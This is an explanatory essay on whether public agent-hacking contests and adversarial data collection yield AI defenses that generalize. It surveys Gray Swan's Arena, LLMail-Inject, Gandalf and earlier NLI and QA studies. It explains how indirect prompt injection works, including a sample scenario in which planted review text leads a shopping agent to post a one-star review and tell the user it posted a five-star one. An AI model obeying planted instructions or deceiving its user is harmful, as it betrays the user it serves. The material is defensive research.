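# Whether crowdsourced attacks on AI agents yield defenses that generalize

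## How public agent-hacking games work and what it means for a defense to generalize

Public agent-hacking games are online contests in which anyone can try to trick an AI agent into doing something it shouldn't, usually for prize money or a place on a leaderboard. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools such as email, a browser or a code shell. AI companies and government institutes sponsor the contests partly because fixed tests become outdated. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) argues that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers keep adapting their methods to new targets and defenses.

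Each contest produces an attack log that records every attempt, the agent's response, and whether the attempt succeeded. Some logs hold more than a million attempts. Developers can train agents on these logs to try to make them safer, but researchers disagree about how far such training protects an agent against attacks that no player tried.

In October 2026, the Pittsburgh security company Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform with its largest competition so far, offering $300,000 in prizes (Kahn 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

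### How an attack reaches an agent

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent works. The developer supplies standing instructions and the user supplies a task, and the agent can trust both. At each step the model writes reasoning and may call a tool. The tool returns data, such as an email, a web page or the output of a command, and that data joins the text the model reads at the next step. The loop ends when the model takes a step without calling a tool.

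The data comes from outside, so it is untrusted. But the model receives everything as text, and language models cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from text in a document. In an indirect prompt injection, which CAISI also calls agent hijacking, an attacker exploits this weakness by planting instructions in content an agent reads, in order to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. The attacker can do this without ever talking to the agent, for example by sending the user an email or posting a product review. Once the planted text is in the model's context, it stays there for every later step.

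In a chatbot jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the request itself is harmful, so the chatbot only needs to refuse. An agent facing a prompt injection, however, is doing a legitimate task for an innocent user, and the data it needs is often in the same email as the attack, so it has to ignore the planted text and still finish the task.

He and colleagues therefore ask two yes-or-no questions about every attacked run: did the agent carry out the attacker's task, and did it complete the user's? A good defense produces "no" and "yes". If both answers are "no", the agent blocked the attack by abandoning the user's task, which is a partial success for an attacker who only wanted to cause disruption. The worst result is arguably "yes" to both, because the user sees a finished job and has no reason to investigate.

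Three measures follow from this:

- Attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's task.
- Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks, with no attack present, that a defended agent still completes.

A low attack success rate is weak evidence of a good defense on its own, since an agent that refuses all work has a rate of zero. Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* that agents hardened with standard methods can learn to quit whenever data looks suspicious.

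### One contest, from scenario to log

Gray Swan built its Indirect Prompt Injection Arena with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several leading AI developers. The results it published in March 2026 cover 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. Dziemian (2026) reported them in rounder figures in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. The agents in these scenarios call tools such as a calendar or a smart-home control, write code, or operate a computer through its screen.

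A participant chooses a scenario and a model whose name the site hides, writes a text, runs it, reads the agent's response and the scores, and tries again. In one scenario, a simulated user asks a shopping agent to post a five-star review of a product. The agent looks up the existing reviews, one of which includes the participant's text. That text has to make the agent post a one-star review and tell the user that it posted a five-star one. One entry that worked in this scenario impersonated an authority, a common type of attack.

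An attack succeeds only if it passes two judges. The tool judge is ordinary code that checks whether the agent took the harmful action, for example by calling the right function with the right arguments. The prompt judge is a language model that reads the conversation with the attacker's text removed and scores the agent's last turn from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, such as whether the agent did not mention the planted instruction.

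One attempt shows why two judges are needed. The user asked for one pack of coffee, and the attacker wanted the agent to buy three. The agent ignored the injection and bought one. Its response contained nothing suspicious, so the prompt judge passed it, and only the tool judge recorded that the attack had failed.

Because an attack must meet both requirements to count as a success, it is logged as a failure if the agent takes the harmful action but mentions it to the user. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of chats, and only about 53% of those cases also passed the prompt judge, so nearly half of its harmful actions are logged as failed attacks. A developer who sorted the log by its success label alone would train a defense to treat those attacks as harmless.

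The counts narrow quickly. Participants ran 271,588 chats with the agents and sent in 67,634 of them as submissions, of which 8,648 passed the judges. If every chat counts as an attempt, the overall success rate is

8,648 / 271,588 ≈ 3.2%.

The attack success rate is 12.8% if only submissions count. When every chat counts, the rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025. Despite this low rate per attempt, participants still broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results (four others were a pilot).

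Gray Swan then built a benchmark of 2,679 attacks from the successful ones, removing duplicates and keeping up to nine for each pairing of model and scenario. More of the attacks come from models that were easier to break, with 344 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 from Claude Opus 4.5. A new defense that scores well on this benchmark has therefore mostly blocked attacks that worked on weaker models, and CAISI reports that such attacks were less likely to transfer to stronger ones.

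Some conditions made attacks easier than they would be outside a game. Attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organizers also asked vendors to switch off any separate filters, so the figures describe the models alone and are of little use for judging complete products. The organizers ran each attack once per model. When they later replayed the benchmark attacks on the models those attacks had originally beaten, many failed, so some of the logged successes were due to chance.

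Few outsiders can study this log. Each developer received the attacks on its own models, and the UK institute and CAISI received the full set. The public got the contest software and 95 attacks on one open-weight model, which were chosen because they failed on all the closed models. The contest is now held regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, lists six editions between the last quarter of 2025 and August 2026.

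### The other games

Most public research relies on other logs, the oldest of which come from chatbots without tools. In Tensor Trust, a browser game from 2023, each player protects a simulated bank account with a written defense and a secret access code, and tries to get the chatbot to open other players' accounts. The chatbot mainly ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In their paper *Tensor Trust*, Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) released 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defenses from the game.

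HackAPrompt, also from 2023, set ten challenges in which contestants had to make one of three models output a fixed phrase or a hidden key. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest collected more than 600,000 prompts from over 2,800 people.

In Gandalf, a game the security company Lakera has kept online since May 2023, players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password at increasingly difficult levels. More than a million people have played it. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) released 279,675 prompts that 15,448 users wrote in October and November 2024. In a newer version, Gandalf: Agent Breaker, players attack ten simulated agent applications. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) reports that Agent Breaker's trial run produced 194,331 distinct attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded.

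LLMail-Inject is closer to the Arena. From December 2024 to April 2025, its players attacked an email assistant by sending it an email. To succeed, the email had to be among the messages the assistant read, get past a defense, and trigger a tool call with the correct details. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports 839 participants and 461,640 submissions, including 208,095 distinct prompts. The whole log is public.

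The largest of these agent contests, the Agent Red Teaming challenge, ran on Gray Swan's platform from March 8 to April 6, 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and over 62,000 attempts succeeded. Players succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they attacked through the chat window and in 27.1% when they attacked through planted data, which suggests that developers had by then done more to prevent jailbreaks than injections.

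These success rates are hard to interpret without knowing which attempts they count. HackAPrompt had an anonymous playground for practice and a separate channel for official entries. Against the same models, the success rate was 7.7% in the playground and 83.2% among official entries. The Agent Red Teaming challenge's organizers report an average success rate of 12.7% per user session, but dividing the successes by all 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%.

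### From a log to a defense

All of these games are adversarial data collection, which means rewarding people for writing inputs that a live model gets wrong. Players see at once whether an attempt worked, so they concentrate on areas where the model seems weak. A round is one cycle of collecting attacks on a model and then retraining it on them. In the next round, players attack the retrained model, so any attack that succeeds is one that the earlier training did not stop.

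Few contests complete the cycle in public. LLMail-Inject came close. Between its two phases, the organizers blocked slight rewordings of earlier attacks, updated one detector and improved the instructions of another, but they did not retrain the email assistant's own model on the logged attacks. The weekly waves of the Agent Red Teaming challenge added new scenarios, which is different from updating the defenses. Gray Swan's recurring Arena amounts to a series of rounds whenever a developer trains its next model on the attacks it received.

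A developer can use a log of attacks in two main ways. One is adversarial training, which updates the agent's own model on the attacks so that it resists them. The other is to train a separate detector to flag incoming content that looks like an attack, without changing the agent's model. LLMail-Inject included several detectors. One classified the text of the email. Another, TaskTracker, compared the model's internal activity before and after it read outside data for signs that its task had drifted.

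A model trained to resist attacks can still follow an attacker's instructions, or it can refuse so much that it can't do its job. A detector can miss an attack or flag a harmless email. If the system discards flagged emails, the user also loses any legitimate content in them.

Detectors and adversarial training also each need data that an attack log does not contain. A detector needs examples of ordinary messages as well as attacks, and those have to come from elsewhere. Just to measure how much Gandalf's defenses hurt legitimate users, Pfister and colleagues had to take everyday requests from another dataset and write some borderline ones by hand. Adversarial training needs an example of the right behavior for each attack. In one method that He and colleagues describe, the original agent runs on a clean copy of the task and is then trained to take the same actions when the injection is present.

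### What "generalize" can mean

A claim that a defense generalizes can mean at least six things, and success at one is weak evidence for the others.

The easiest kind of generalization is resistance to new wording, where the attacker keeps the same technique (the way the attack overrides the user's instruction) and changes the phrasing. Resistance to new techniques is much harder, and a large log of attacks does not guarantee it. He and colleagues trained two copies of the same small model, one on 7,132 successful attacks from one automated tool and the other on 4,282 from another. They then tested both on three kinds of attack that neither had seen. The strongest succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the model with the larger training set and on 11 against the other. The sample is small, and the team had picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already succeeded on them. Still, the larger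 training set gave the weaker defense in three of the four setups they ran. They attribute this partly to repetition, because a tool that finds one working technique tends to reword it thousands of times. Human crowds may behave differently.

A defense might also face new attackers, people whose attempts are not in the training data. This is a separate question because players copy each other. In Tensor Trust, players could read every attack on their own account and reuse it, and *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studies what they did with that history. If one player's attacks are used for training and a copycat's for testing, the defense has effectively been trained on the test attacks. Tensor Trust and LLMail-Inject label each attempt with a player or team, so researchers can split the data by attacker. They can't do this with HackAPrompt's playground log because it is anonymous.

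The agent's job may then change, for example from reading email to writing code, or the developer may replace the underlying model. Abdelnabi and colleagues showed that attacks from their email game also worked on simple coding and file-management agents. This is evidence that attacks carry over to new tasks, but it leaves open whether a defense trained on the email attacks would also carry over.

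The last and hardest case is an attacker who adapts. He and colleagues point out that researchers use "adaptive" both for an attacker who knows how the defense works and for one who keeps revising an attack after watching it fail. LLMail-Inject's players did both. But replaying their logged emails against a new defense is a static attack, because nobody revises the emails when the defense blocks them. Static and adaptive attacks can produce very different results. Zorz reports that off-the-shelf attacks got through He and colleagues' own hardened agents on less than half a percent of attempts on average, while attackers who rewrote their injections for about 250 tries broke up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. The first figure is a share of attempts and the second is a share of tasks, so their ratio doesn't measure how much adapting helps.

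In all six senses, a defense generalizes only if the agent keeps its ability to complete tasks when it isn't under attack. In He and colleagues' test, the small model completed 64.95% of clean tasks after being trained to resist attacks, up from 61.86% before, so resistance doesn't have to make an agent less useful.

A defense can generalize in one sense but not another. Suppose a company has an agent that reads suppliers' emails and pays their invoices. The company holds a month-long contest and trains the agent's model on the 5,000 attacks that worked, nearly all of which impersonate someone in authority, and then runs seven tests.

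| Test (all figures invented) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Logged attacks in new words, ASR per attempt | 40% | 1% |
| Attacks by players kept out of training, ASR per attempt | 40% | 3% |
| A technique absent from the log, ASR per attempt | 35% | 31% |
| Logged attacks moved to a calendar agent, ASR per attempt | 38% | 12% |
| Logged attacks on a second model trained on the same log, ASR per attempt | 45% | 5% |
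| Tasks broken by an attacker with 200 tries at each | 90% | 80% |
| Ordinary invoices paid, no attack present | 95% | 82% |

The model has learned to distrust messages that claim authority. This defense works against reworded attacks and against new attackers who use the same trick, and a second model can learn it from the same log. It does little against planted text that uses a different trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. An attacker with 200 tries stops impersonating after the first few failures and looks for something else. Benign utility falls because the agent now ignores some emails about invoices from real finance directors. The company could truthfully say it had cut attack success from 40% to 1%, even though a patient attacker would still succeed on four tasks out of five.

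## The case that many rounds of human attacks build lasting robustness

The hypothetical invoice company ran one contest, trained its agent on the attacks it collected, and stopped. Some researchers would say that stopping was the mistake. Once the retrained agent ignored impersonation, the company could have run the contest again, and players would have had to look for tricks that weren't in the first log. A second retraining would have dealt with those, and the company could have repeated the process for as long as players kept winning.

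### The coverage argument

Developers write tests for failures they have already thought of. People attacking a live model find others, which *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) calls "unknown unknowns". Dynabench was a web platform where anyone could try to fool language models, so that researchers could retrain the models on the results.

This argument depends mainly on the reward. Players earn it only by beating the current model, so a trick stops earning the reward once the developer has trained the model on it, and players then have a reason to invent a different one. Each round should therefore add new failures to the log. After enough rounds, the log covers most of what can go wrong, and a model trained on all of it has few weaknesses left. Kiela and colleagues expected people to remove any bias in a model "in the limit" by exploiting it.

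For many rounds of attacks to build lasting robustness, the attacks have to "sufficiently cover the space of catastrophic inputs", as Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) write in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. This is a demanding condition, because attackers have to try new tricks instead of rewording old ones, and the model has to learn the tricks and not just the examples, without forgetting earlier lessons. There also have to be few enough tricks to work through.

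Kiela and colleagues suggested ways to address some of the obvious problems. A model could lose earlier fixes as its developer adds new ones, so they recommended testing it on every past round as well as the latest. Players could also tailor their attacks to one model's quirks, which a developer can counter by having them attack several models with different designs. They suggested mixing in ordinary examples to keep the data from becoming too strange. They were less sure that data collected this way is good for training in general.

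### Early evidence, 2019 to 2022

The early studies used classifiers, small models that read a text and output a label. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a classifier would mark as safe. Each worker could score up to five points, with two tries at each point. The average score was 4.56 against the original classifier, 2.56 after one retraining and 1.6 after two.

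The workers also changed what they wrote. About 18% of the offensive messages contained profanity when workers had no model to beat, but only 1.2% did by the third round, when workers relied more on negation. On test messages from all three rounds, the final classifier had an F1 score of 67.6, compared with 41.8 for a classifier trained on the same number of messages written with no model to beat. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of offensive messages a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. However, the F1 score on the original data, comments from Wikipedia, fell from 83.3 to 78.0.

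After three rounds had made it harder to get single messages past the classifier, Dinan and colleagues let workers write a reply within a conversation. This small change raised the average score from 1.6 back to 2.89, because a remark that is harmless on its own can be cruel as a reply.

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had 20 trained annotators try to trick a hate speech classifier over four rounds. The share of entries that succeeded fell from 54.7% to 34.3%, 27.8% and then 27.7%. The last retraining hardly changed the rate, though Vidgen and colleagues think this understates progress because the annotators were getting better at tricking the model. On HateCheck, a separate suite of 3,728 test cases, accuracy rose from 60% to 95%. This large gain is weaker evidence of generalization than it would otherwise be, because in the second round the annotators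 were given a list of known weak points much like the ones HateCheck tests. Vidgen and colleagues warn that the suite may not be truly independent.

The largest of these projects concerned natural language inference, the task of judging whether a statement follows from a passage. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues collected three rounds of statements written to fool a model, using a stronger model after the first round. Counting only errors that other people confirmed, writers fooled the model with 18.3% of their statements in the first round, 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third. The third round added new kinds of text, such as news and fiction. On Wikipedia passages alone, its rate was 6.9%. The second round brought both a better model and more training data, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the adversarial data.

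Comparing the same model with and without the new training data is more informative. Adding data from the three rounds to the training of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, raised its accuracy from 54.0% to 73.8% on the first round's test set, from 24.2% to 48.9% on the second, and from 22.4% to 44.4% on the third. Guessing would get 33%. Its accuracy on two older benchmarks barely changed. It also did fairly well on statements by writers whose work was never in the training data, scoring 49.7% compared with 53.7% overall.

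The gains on the second and third rounds are weaker evidence of robustness, however. Nie and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the statements without the passages, which makes the task impossible to do properly. It scored 46.3% and 42.8%, within three points of the full model. The cause could be dataset artifacts, which are regularities that come from how data was collected and let a model guess the label without doing the task. Nie and colleagues instead think the test sets were too hard for models of the time. In support, they found that RoBERTa trained on the adversarial data alone scored about 86% on one of the older benchmarks, so the data did teach the task.

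Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, ran the project closest to security. They wanted a classifier that would never let through a story continuation in which somebody gets hurt. Over three rounds of attacks, the time a contractor needed to find a failure roughly doubled, from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool that suggested edits and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The classifier still had failures, and its miss rate on ordinary text did not improve.

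Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* reports that, after the paper was published, a staff member took about 40 minutes to write a description of a grotesque injury that the classifier passed as safe. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier spotting signs of the contractors' attacks. They had updated the model only once while using their final attack tool, and many contractors found a simple tactic and repeated it. The team thought that more rounds, with retraining after every small batch, might have forced contractors to explore more widely.

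### Twenty rounds on ten passages

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) asked what would happen if people collected adversarial training data for years. To approximate this in less time, they limited the task to ten short passages from old books, on subjects such as the physics of sound, the trial of Socrates and one of Napoleon's battles.

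A model has to label a statement "entailed" or "not entailed" by a passage. One passage, about the childhood of the scientist Michael Faraday, mentions that his father was the third of ten children and that his mother was Margaret Hastwell. It entails that Faraday had at least nine uncles and aunts, but not that his wife was named Margaret Hastwell.

The team collected 550 statements a round for 20 rounds, in three separate arms with different workers:

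- In the first arm, workers wrote statements with no model to beat, which is how researchers usually collect such data.
- In the second, they tried to fool a model that stayed the same throughout.
- In the third, they tried to fool a model that the team retrained after every round on everything collected in that arm.

Workers in the second and third arms saw the model's answer at once and earned a bonus for each statement that fooled the model, if other workers agreed on the correct label. A round took about a day. After the team discarded statements with disputed labels, roughly 7,000 remained in each arm, or about 700 per passage. The team then trained identical copies of the starting model, a version of RoBERTa, on each arm's data, so that any difference in the results came from the data.

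The test set is the most valuable part of the design. An earlier randomized study of question answering found that one round of adversarial data helped only on adversarial tests, so Wallace and colleagues needed a test that no one had written to fool a model. Three of them wrote 680 statements about the ten passages, and five outside researchers wrote another 320. Crowdworkers then checked the statements, and the team dropped 21 for which too few workers chose the intended label.

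For the first four rounds, ordinary data, from the arm with no model, gave the best accuracy. Its gains then flattened, while those from the third arm's data continued. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the third arm's data scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, which implies a score of about 79% for the latter. It also beat the model trained on the second arm's data, though the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker. Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues judged it worth the money.

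The timing matters as much as the size of the final gap, because a team that stopped after three rounds, as Nie and colleagues did, would have concluded that ordinary data was better.

The share of statements that fooled the model stayed roughly level in the second arm and fell in the third. The coverage argument predicts this, but it would also happen if workers kept writing the same things and the model learned to handle them. To distinguish these explanations, the team measured the statements themselves, in samples of equal size.

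| Measure | No model | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Distinct word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity of each statement to its closest match (lower is more varied) | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Reading level (higher is harder) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy of a model that sees only the statement | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
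| Entailed share of statements that mostly reuse the passage's words | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

The similarity scores are the best support here for the coverage argument. Workers facing a fixed model wrote statements slightly more alike than workers facing no model, presumably because a trick that works once keeps working. Retraining the model reversed this difference. The statements' grammar also grew steadily more complex over the rounds in the retraining arm, while its complexity stayed about the same in the other two. These differences are small but in the predicted direction.

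Retraining did less to reduce dataset artifacts, which the last two rows cover. A model that sees only the statement did about equally well on both adversarial arms, so having any model to beat seems to have been enough to lower its score. Part of the drop arose because the ordinary data had more statements that do not follow from the passage (58.5%, against 54.6% in the third arm), which makes blind guessing easier. The statement-only model beat always answering "not entailed" by about 17 points on the ordinary data and 15 on the third arm's, so most of the artifact remained after 20 rounds.

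The team stopped collecting data because accuracy on its validation data had begun to level off. People scored 93.2% on the expert test, well above the best model, even though the model had seen hundreds of statements about the same passages. There are theories of why repeated rounds stall, but a weak model could also explain it. The team also trained a different model, ALBERT, on the same data. ALBERT reached 83.1% with the ordinary data, 84.6% with the second arm's and 85.8% with the third's, so the advantage carried over but shrank.

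Twenty rounds improved accuracy on the ten passages but nothing else the team measured. On two outside test sets, the models from all three arms did about as well as each other and as the starting model.

### From ten passages to agents

The equivalent result for agents would be that many rounds of attacks on ten fixed scenarios make an agent better at handling new texts in those ten scenarios. That might be useful to a company whose agent does one narrow job. The study offers no direct evidence that the benefit would extend to a general assistant, which reads documents nobody has seen before and keeps getting new tools. Its main test also measured accuracy on hard questions, with nobody trying to fool the final model. In the last round of attacks, workers who tried to fool the model still could.

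Natural language inference also has right answers that people can agree on. This limits what workers can submit, because a statement earns the bonus only if other people understand it and label it the same way. People attacking an agent have no such limit, because any text counts if the agent acts on it. Someone also has to define what counts as a successful attack. Nie and colleagues doubted whether their method would extend to models that generate text, while Kiela and colleagues thought it could if people judged whether each output was good enough.

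The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena shows that judging whether an attack succeeded is manageable. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that code checked for the harmful action in 39 of the 41 scenarios. Whether an agent opened a garage door is as clear-cut as whether a statement follows from a passage. Judging concealment is less clear-cut, because the organizers based the passing mark on experience with earlier contests.

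The range of possible attacks is the harder problem. Dziemian and colleagues ranked attack strategies by success rate separately for tool-calling, coding and computer-use agents, and only one strategy made the top three for more than one kind of agent. A defense could go through many rounds of attacks on email and calendar tools and still protect a code repository poorly, much as Dinan and colleagues' classifier handled conversations poorly.

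Successful attacks in the Arena kept coming at a roughly constant rate for every model. The coverage argument predicts a decline only when developers retrain the model between rounds, and the Arena's models did not change during the contest. In this respect the Arena resembles Wallace and colleagues' second arm, where the success rate also stayed level. The constant rate therefore does not establish that the supply of attacks is endless.

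OpenAI provided a better reason for doubt when it replicated Arena scenarios and attacked its GPT-5.1 model in them. Human attackers succeeded in 13% of the scenarios, while an attacking model OpenAI had trained succeeded in 84%. Retraining GPT-5.1 on the human successes alone would have given it no examples from most of the scenarios in which it was vulnerable.

Defenders can reply that Wallace and colleagues chose a small setting on purpose. With only ten passages, the model improves quickly between rounds, so 20 days of work can stand in for years of data collection on the full task. If retraining between rounds gives better data on ten passages, doing the same on many more should make a model more broadly robust.

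This seems a fair way to compare methods of collecting data. Collecting enough data per scenario is also feasible, since the Agent Red Teaming challenge logged about 1,400 successful attacks per scenario, twice what Wallace and colleagues had per passage. The pace of retraining is more of a problem. Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their benchmark every quarter, and at one retraining per quarter, 20 rounds would take five years. A contest round is far larger than 550 statements, so fewer rounds might be enough. But between retrainings, players have good reason to repeat attacks that work, as Redwood Research's contractors did, and repetition is part of what He and colleagues blamed for the weaker defense in their test.

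The reply also holds only if collection can eventually reach every kind of situation an agent will meet, or if lessons from one situation help in others. For natural language inference, the results on outside test sets are evidence against the second condition, but agents could be different. In the Arena, one family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so a model that learned to resist that family might become safer in many scenarios at once. Testing this would require a version of the 20-round study that uses agents, includes one arm in which the model never changes, and sets aside scenarios that players never see.

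## The case that models learn to beat the crowd and little else

A model trained on the attack family that worked in 21 Arena scenarios might become safer in all 21, or it might learn to recognize only that family. Skeptics of crowdsourced attacks expect the second outcome, and they expect the same from training on the whole log, not only its most repetitive part.

Proponents of this view argue that because players earn a bonus for fooling a particular model, they concentrate on attacks that work against it. The resulting data reflects that model's weaknesses, what the interface lets people type, and what the rules count as a win. It contains few inputs the model already handles well, because those earn nothing. On this view, training on the data should help a model against people playing the same game, but there is no strong reason to expect it to help elsewhere. It could also do harm, because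 the training examples are less like the inputs the model will mostly receive.

### A randomized comparison

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) is the most careful test of this argument. The task was to read a short passage and a question, then mark the words in the passage that answer the question.

The team randomly assigned crowdworkers to three arms. Workers in the first tried to write questions that BERT, a language model from 2018, would get wrong, those in the second did the same with ELECTRA, a model from 2020, and those in the third wrote questions with no model to fool. All three arms used the same pool of 10,000 passages from the openings of Wikipedia articles, and everyone earned $0.75 for writing five questions about a passage. Workers in the two adversarial arms also saw the model's answers and earned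 another $0.15 for each wrong one, so a worker who fooled the model with all five questions doubled their pay. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions, written by 741 people.

Random assignment should make the groups of writers alike apart from the job they do. Comparing an existing adversarial dataset with an existing ordinary one would be less informative, because the two would also differ in their writers, passages, pay and instructions, and any of these could explain a gap in the results. The writers are a particular concern, since people who sign up to trick a model are probably unlike people who sign up to write plain questions, and agent-hacking contests attract only the first kind. The design can't show which part of the job matters, though, because the bonus and the live feedback always came together.

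Kaushik and colleagues also matched the training data passage by passage. If three of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, they put those three into one training set. A second set got three questions picked at random from the same five, whether or not they had fooled BERT. A third got three picked at random from the ordinary questions about that passage. Each set had about 11,300 questions. The team built three more sets in the same way for ELECTRA, then trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on all six sets, ten times each.

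They first tested the models on three older adversarial sets, which other crowdworkers had written to fool RoBERTa, BERT and an earlier model called BiDAF. They scored each model by exact match, the share of answers identical to the correct one. RoBERTa trained on the questions that had fooled BERT beat RoBERTa trained on ordinary questions by 9.1, 9.3 and 6.2 points, according to the paper's text, though the scores in its results table imply 10.2 for the second. But ELECTRA trained on questions written to fool it did no better on the older sets than ELECTRA trained on ordinary ones.

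The team then tested on 12 outside datasets, including biomedical questions, news stories, trivia and school exams. The ordinary questions usually made better training data. BERT did significantly better with them on nine of the 12, and by more than 10 points on six of those. On the biomedical set, for example, it scored 35.1% after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on questions that had fooled it.

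The RoBERTa model with the large gains on adversarial sets scored lower on 11 of the 12 outside sets, by 7.3 points on average. The exception was DROP, which has many arithmetic questions, where it gained almost 10 points. DROP's writers had also tried to write questions that a model would get wrong, so this gain also fits the skeptics' argument.

### Attempts and successes

A log of successful attacks contains only some of what people tried, and the second training set in each group shows how much that selection matters. The table gives average exact-match scores for RoBERTa. The workers had tried to fool a different model, BERT. "Original data" means the 23,100 question-and-answer pairs the team had used to train BERT before the study.

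| RoBERTa's training data | Three older adversarial sets | Twelve outside sets |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Random sample of attempts to fool BERT | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Ordinary questions | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Original data alone | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| Original data plus questions that fooled BERT | 36.9 | 42.2 |
| Original data plus random sample of attempts | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Original data plus ordinary questions | 28.7 | 47.7 |

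Training on the random sample of attempts gave the full benefit on adversarial sets. It lowered scores on the outside sets by 1.3 points, compared with 5.9 for training on the questions that had fooled BERT. Most of the harm in this comparison therefore came from keeping only the successful questions rather than from asking people to be adversarial. BERT and ELECTRA also scored lowest on the outside sets when trained on the successful questions, higher when trained on the sample of attempts and highest when trained on ordinary questions. Kaushik and colleagues similarly concluded that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding.

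Mixing in the original data raised every score, but adding the successes still left RoBERTa 4.4 points worse on the outside sets than adding nothing. Adding the random sample made it slightly better on those sets than adding nothing, and much better on adversarial questions. ELECTRA's gains on the adversarial sets had been smaller before mixing, and afterward some of the advantage over ordinary data was no longer statistically significant.

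Successes alone might make poor training data for at least two reasons, one of which is their limited coverage. BERT was apparently good at questions about dates and people, so workers learned to avoid them. In samples of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the random attempts and 50 of those that fooled BERT. "Who" questions fell from 220 to 182 to 159. Training only on the successes therefore gives a model few examples of a kind of question that is common elsewhere.

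The skew also depended on the target model. Workers facing BERT wrote more questions that needed numerical reasoning than workers facing no model, but workers facing ELECTRA did not. A few workers asked about the passage's structure, which the instructions prohibited. One asked for the largest number in the passage minus one.

The other reason is that workers make mistakes. If a worker marks the wrong answer and the model gives the right one, the system records that the worker fooled the model. Selecting questions that fooled the model therefore also selects mislabeled ones, and the team had other workers check only about a fifth of the questions. Nie and colleagues had a milder version of this problem because they verified all their test examples but not every training example.

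Attack logs have both problems. A log of successes against one agent contains few examples of the techniques that agent already resists, although another agent might need them. It also contains flukes, as the failed replays of the Arena's winning attacks suggest. The parallel is weaker for the remedy, because a failed question still has a correct answer for a model to learn, whereas a failed injection mostly teaches an agent to do what it already does. Failed attacks might still help preserve that behavior during training, but the question-answering results can't show that they would.

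### A second experiment with the opposite result

Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, also assigned question writers at random and found that adversarial data helped on outside datasets. They mainly studied software that suggests questions to workers, but two of their 20 settings left it out and effectively repeated the earlier comparison. They trained ELECTRA on 2,000 questions from each of these two settings and tested it on the same 12 outside datasets. The average F1 score, which here gives partial credit for overlapping words, was 58.8 with adversarial questions and 52.0 with ordinary ones, and the adversarial questions did better on all 12 datasets. When the team mixed in 2,000 older questions, the average gap shrank from 6.8 points to 4.0 (60.1 against 56.1).

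Douwe Kiela worked on both of these experiments and on the 20-round study of ten passages, so the conflict isn't between rival groups of researchers. It probably comes from differences in how the experiments were run. Bartolo and colleagues used a much stronger target model, already trained on earlier adversarial questions. Workers fooled it with 1.9% of their questions, counting only those that other workers confirmed as valid. In the earlier experiment, roughly a quarter of the questions workers wrote to fool BERT were kept as successes.

 

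The adversarial training set in the second experiment therefore consisted almost entirely of failed attempts, so it most resembles the random samples in the first. Together, the experiments suggest that trying to fool a model does little harm to the data, and that most of the harm comes from keeping only the successful attempts. This reading is tentative, partly because the training sets in the second experiment were small. Bartolo and colleagues think that adversarial data helps most when data is scarce, but the 20-round study found the reverse, with ordinary data ahead in the early rounds. Bartolo and colleagues also report a single score for each setting, with no spread across repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is noise.

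### Tests that depend on the model people attacked

Skeptics also object to using such data as a test. Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They worry mainly that it rewards models for being different from current ones instead of better.

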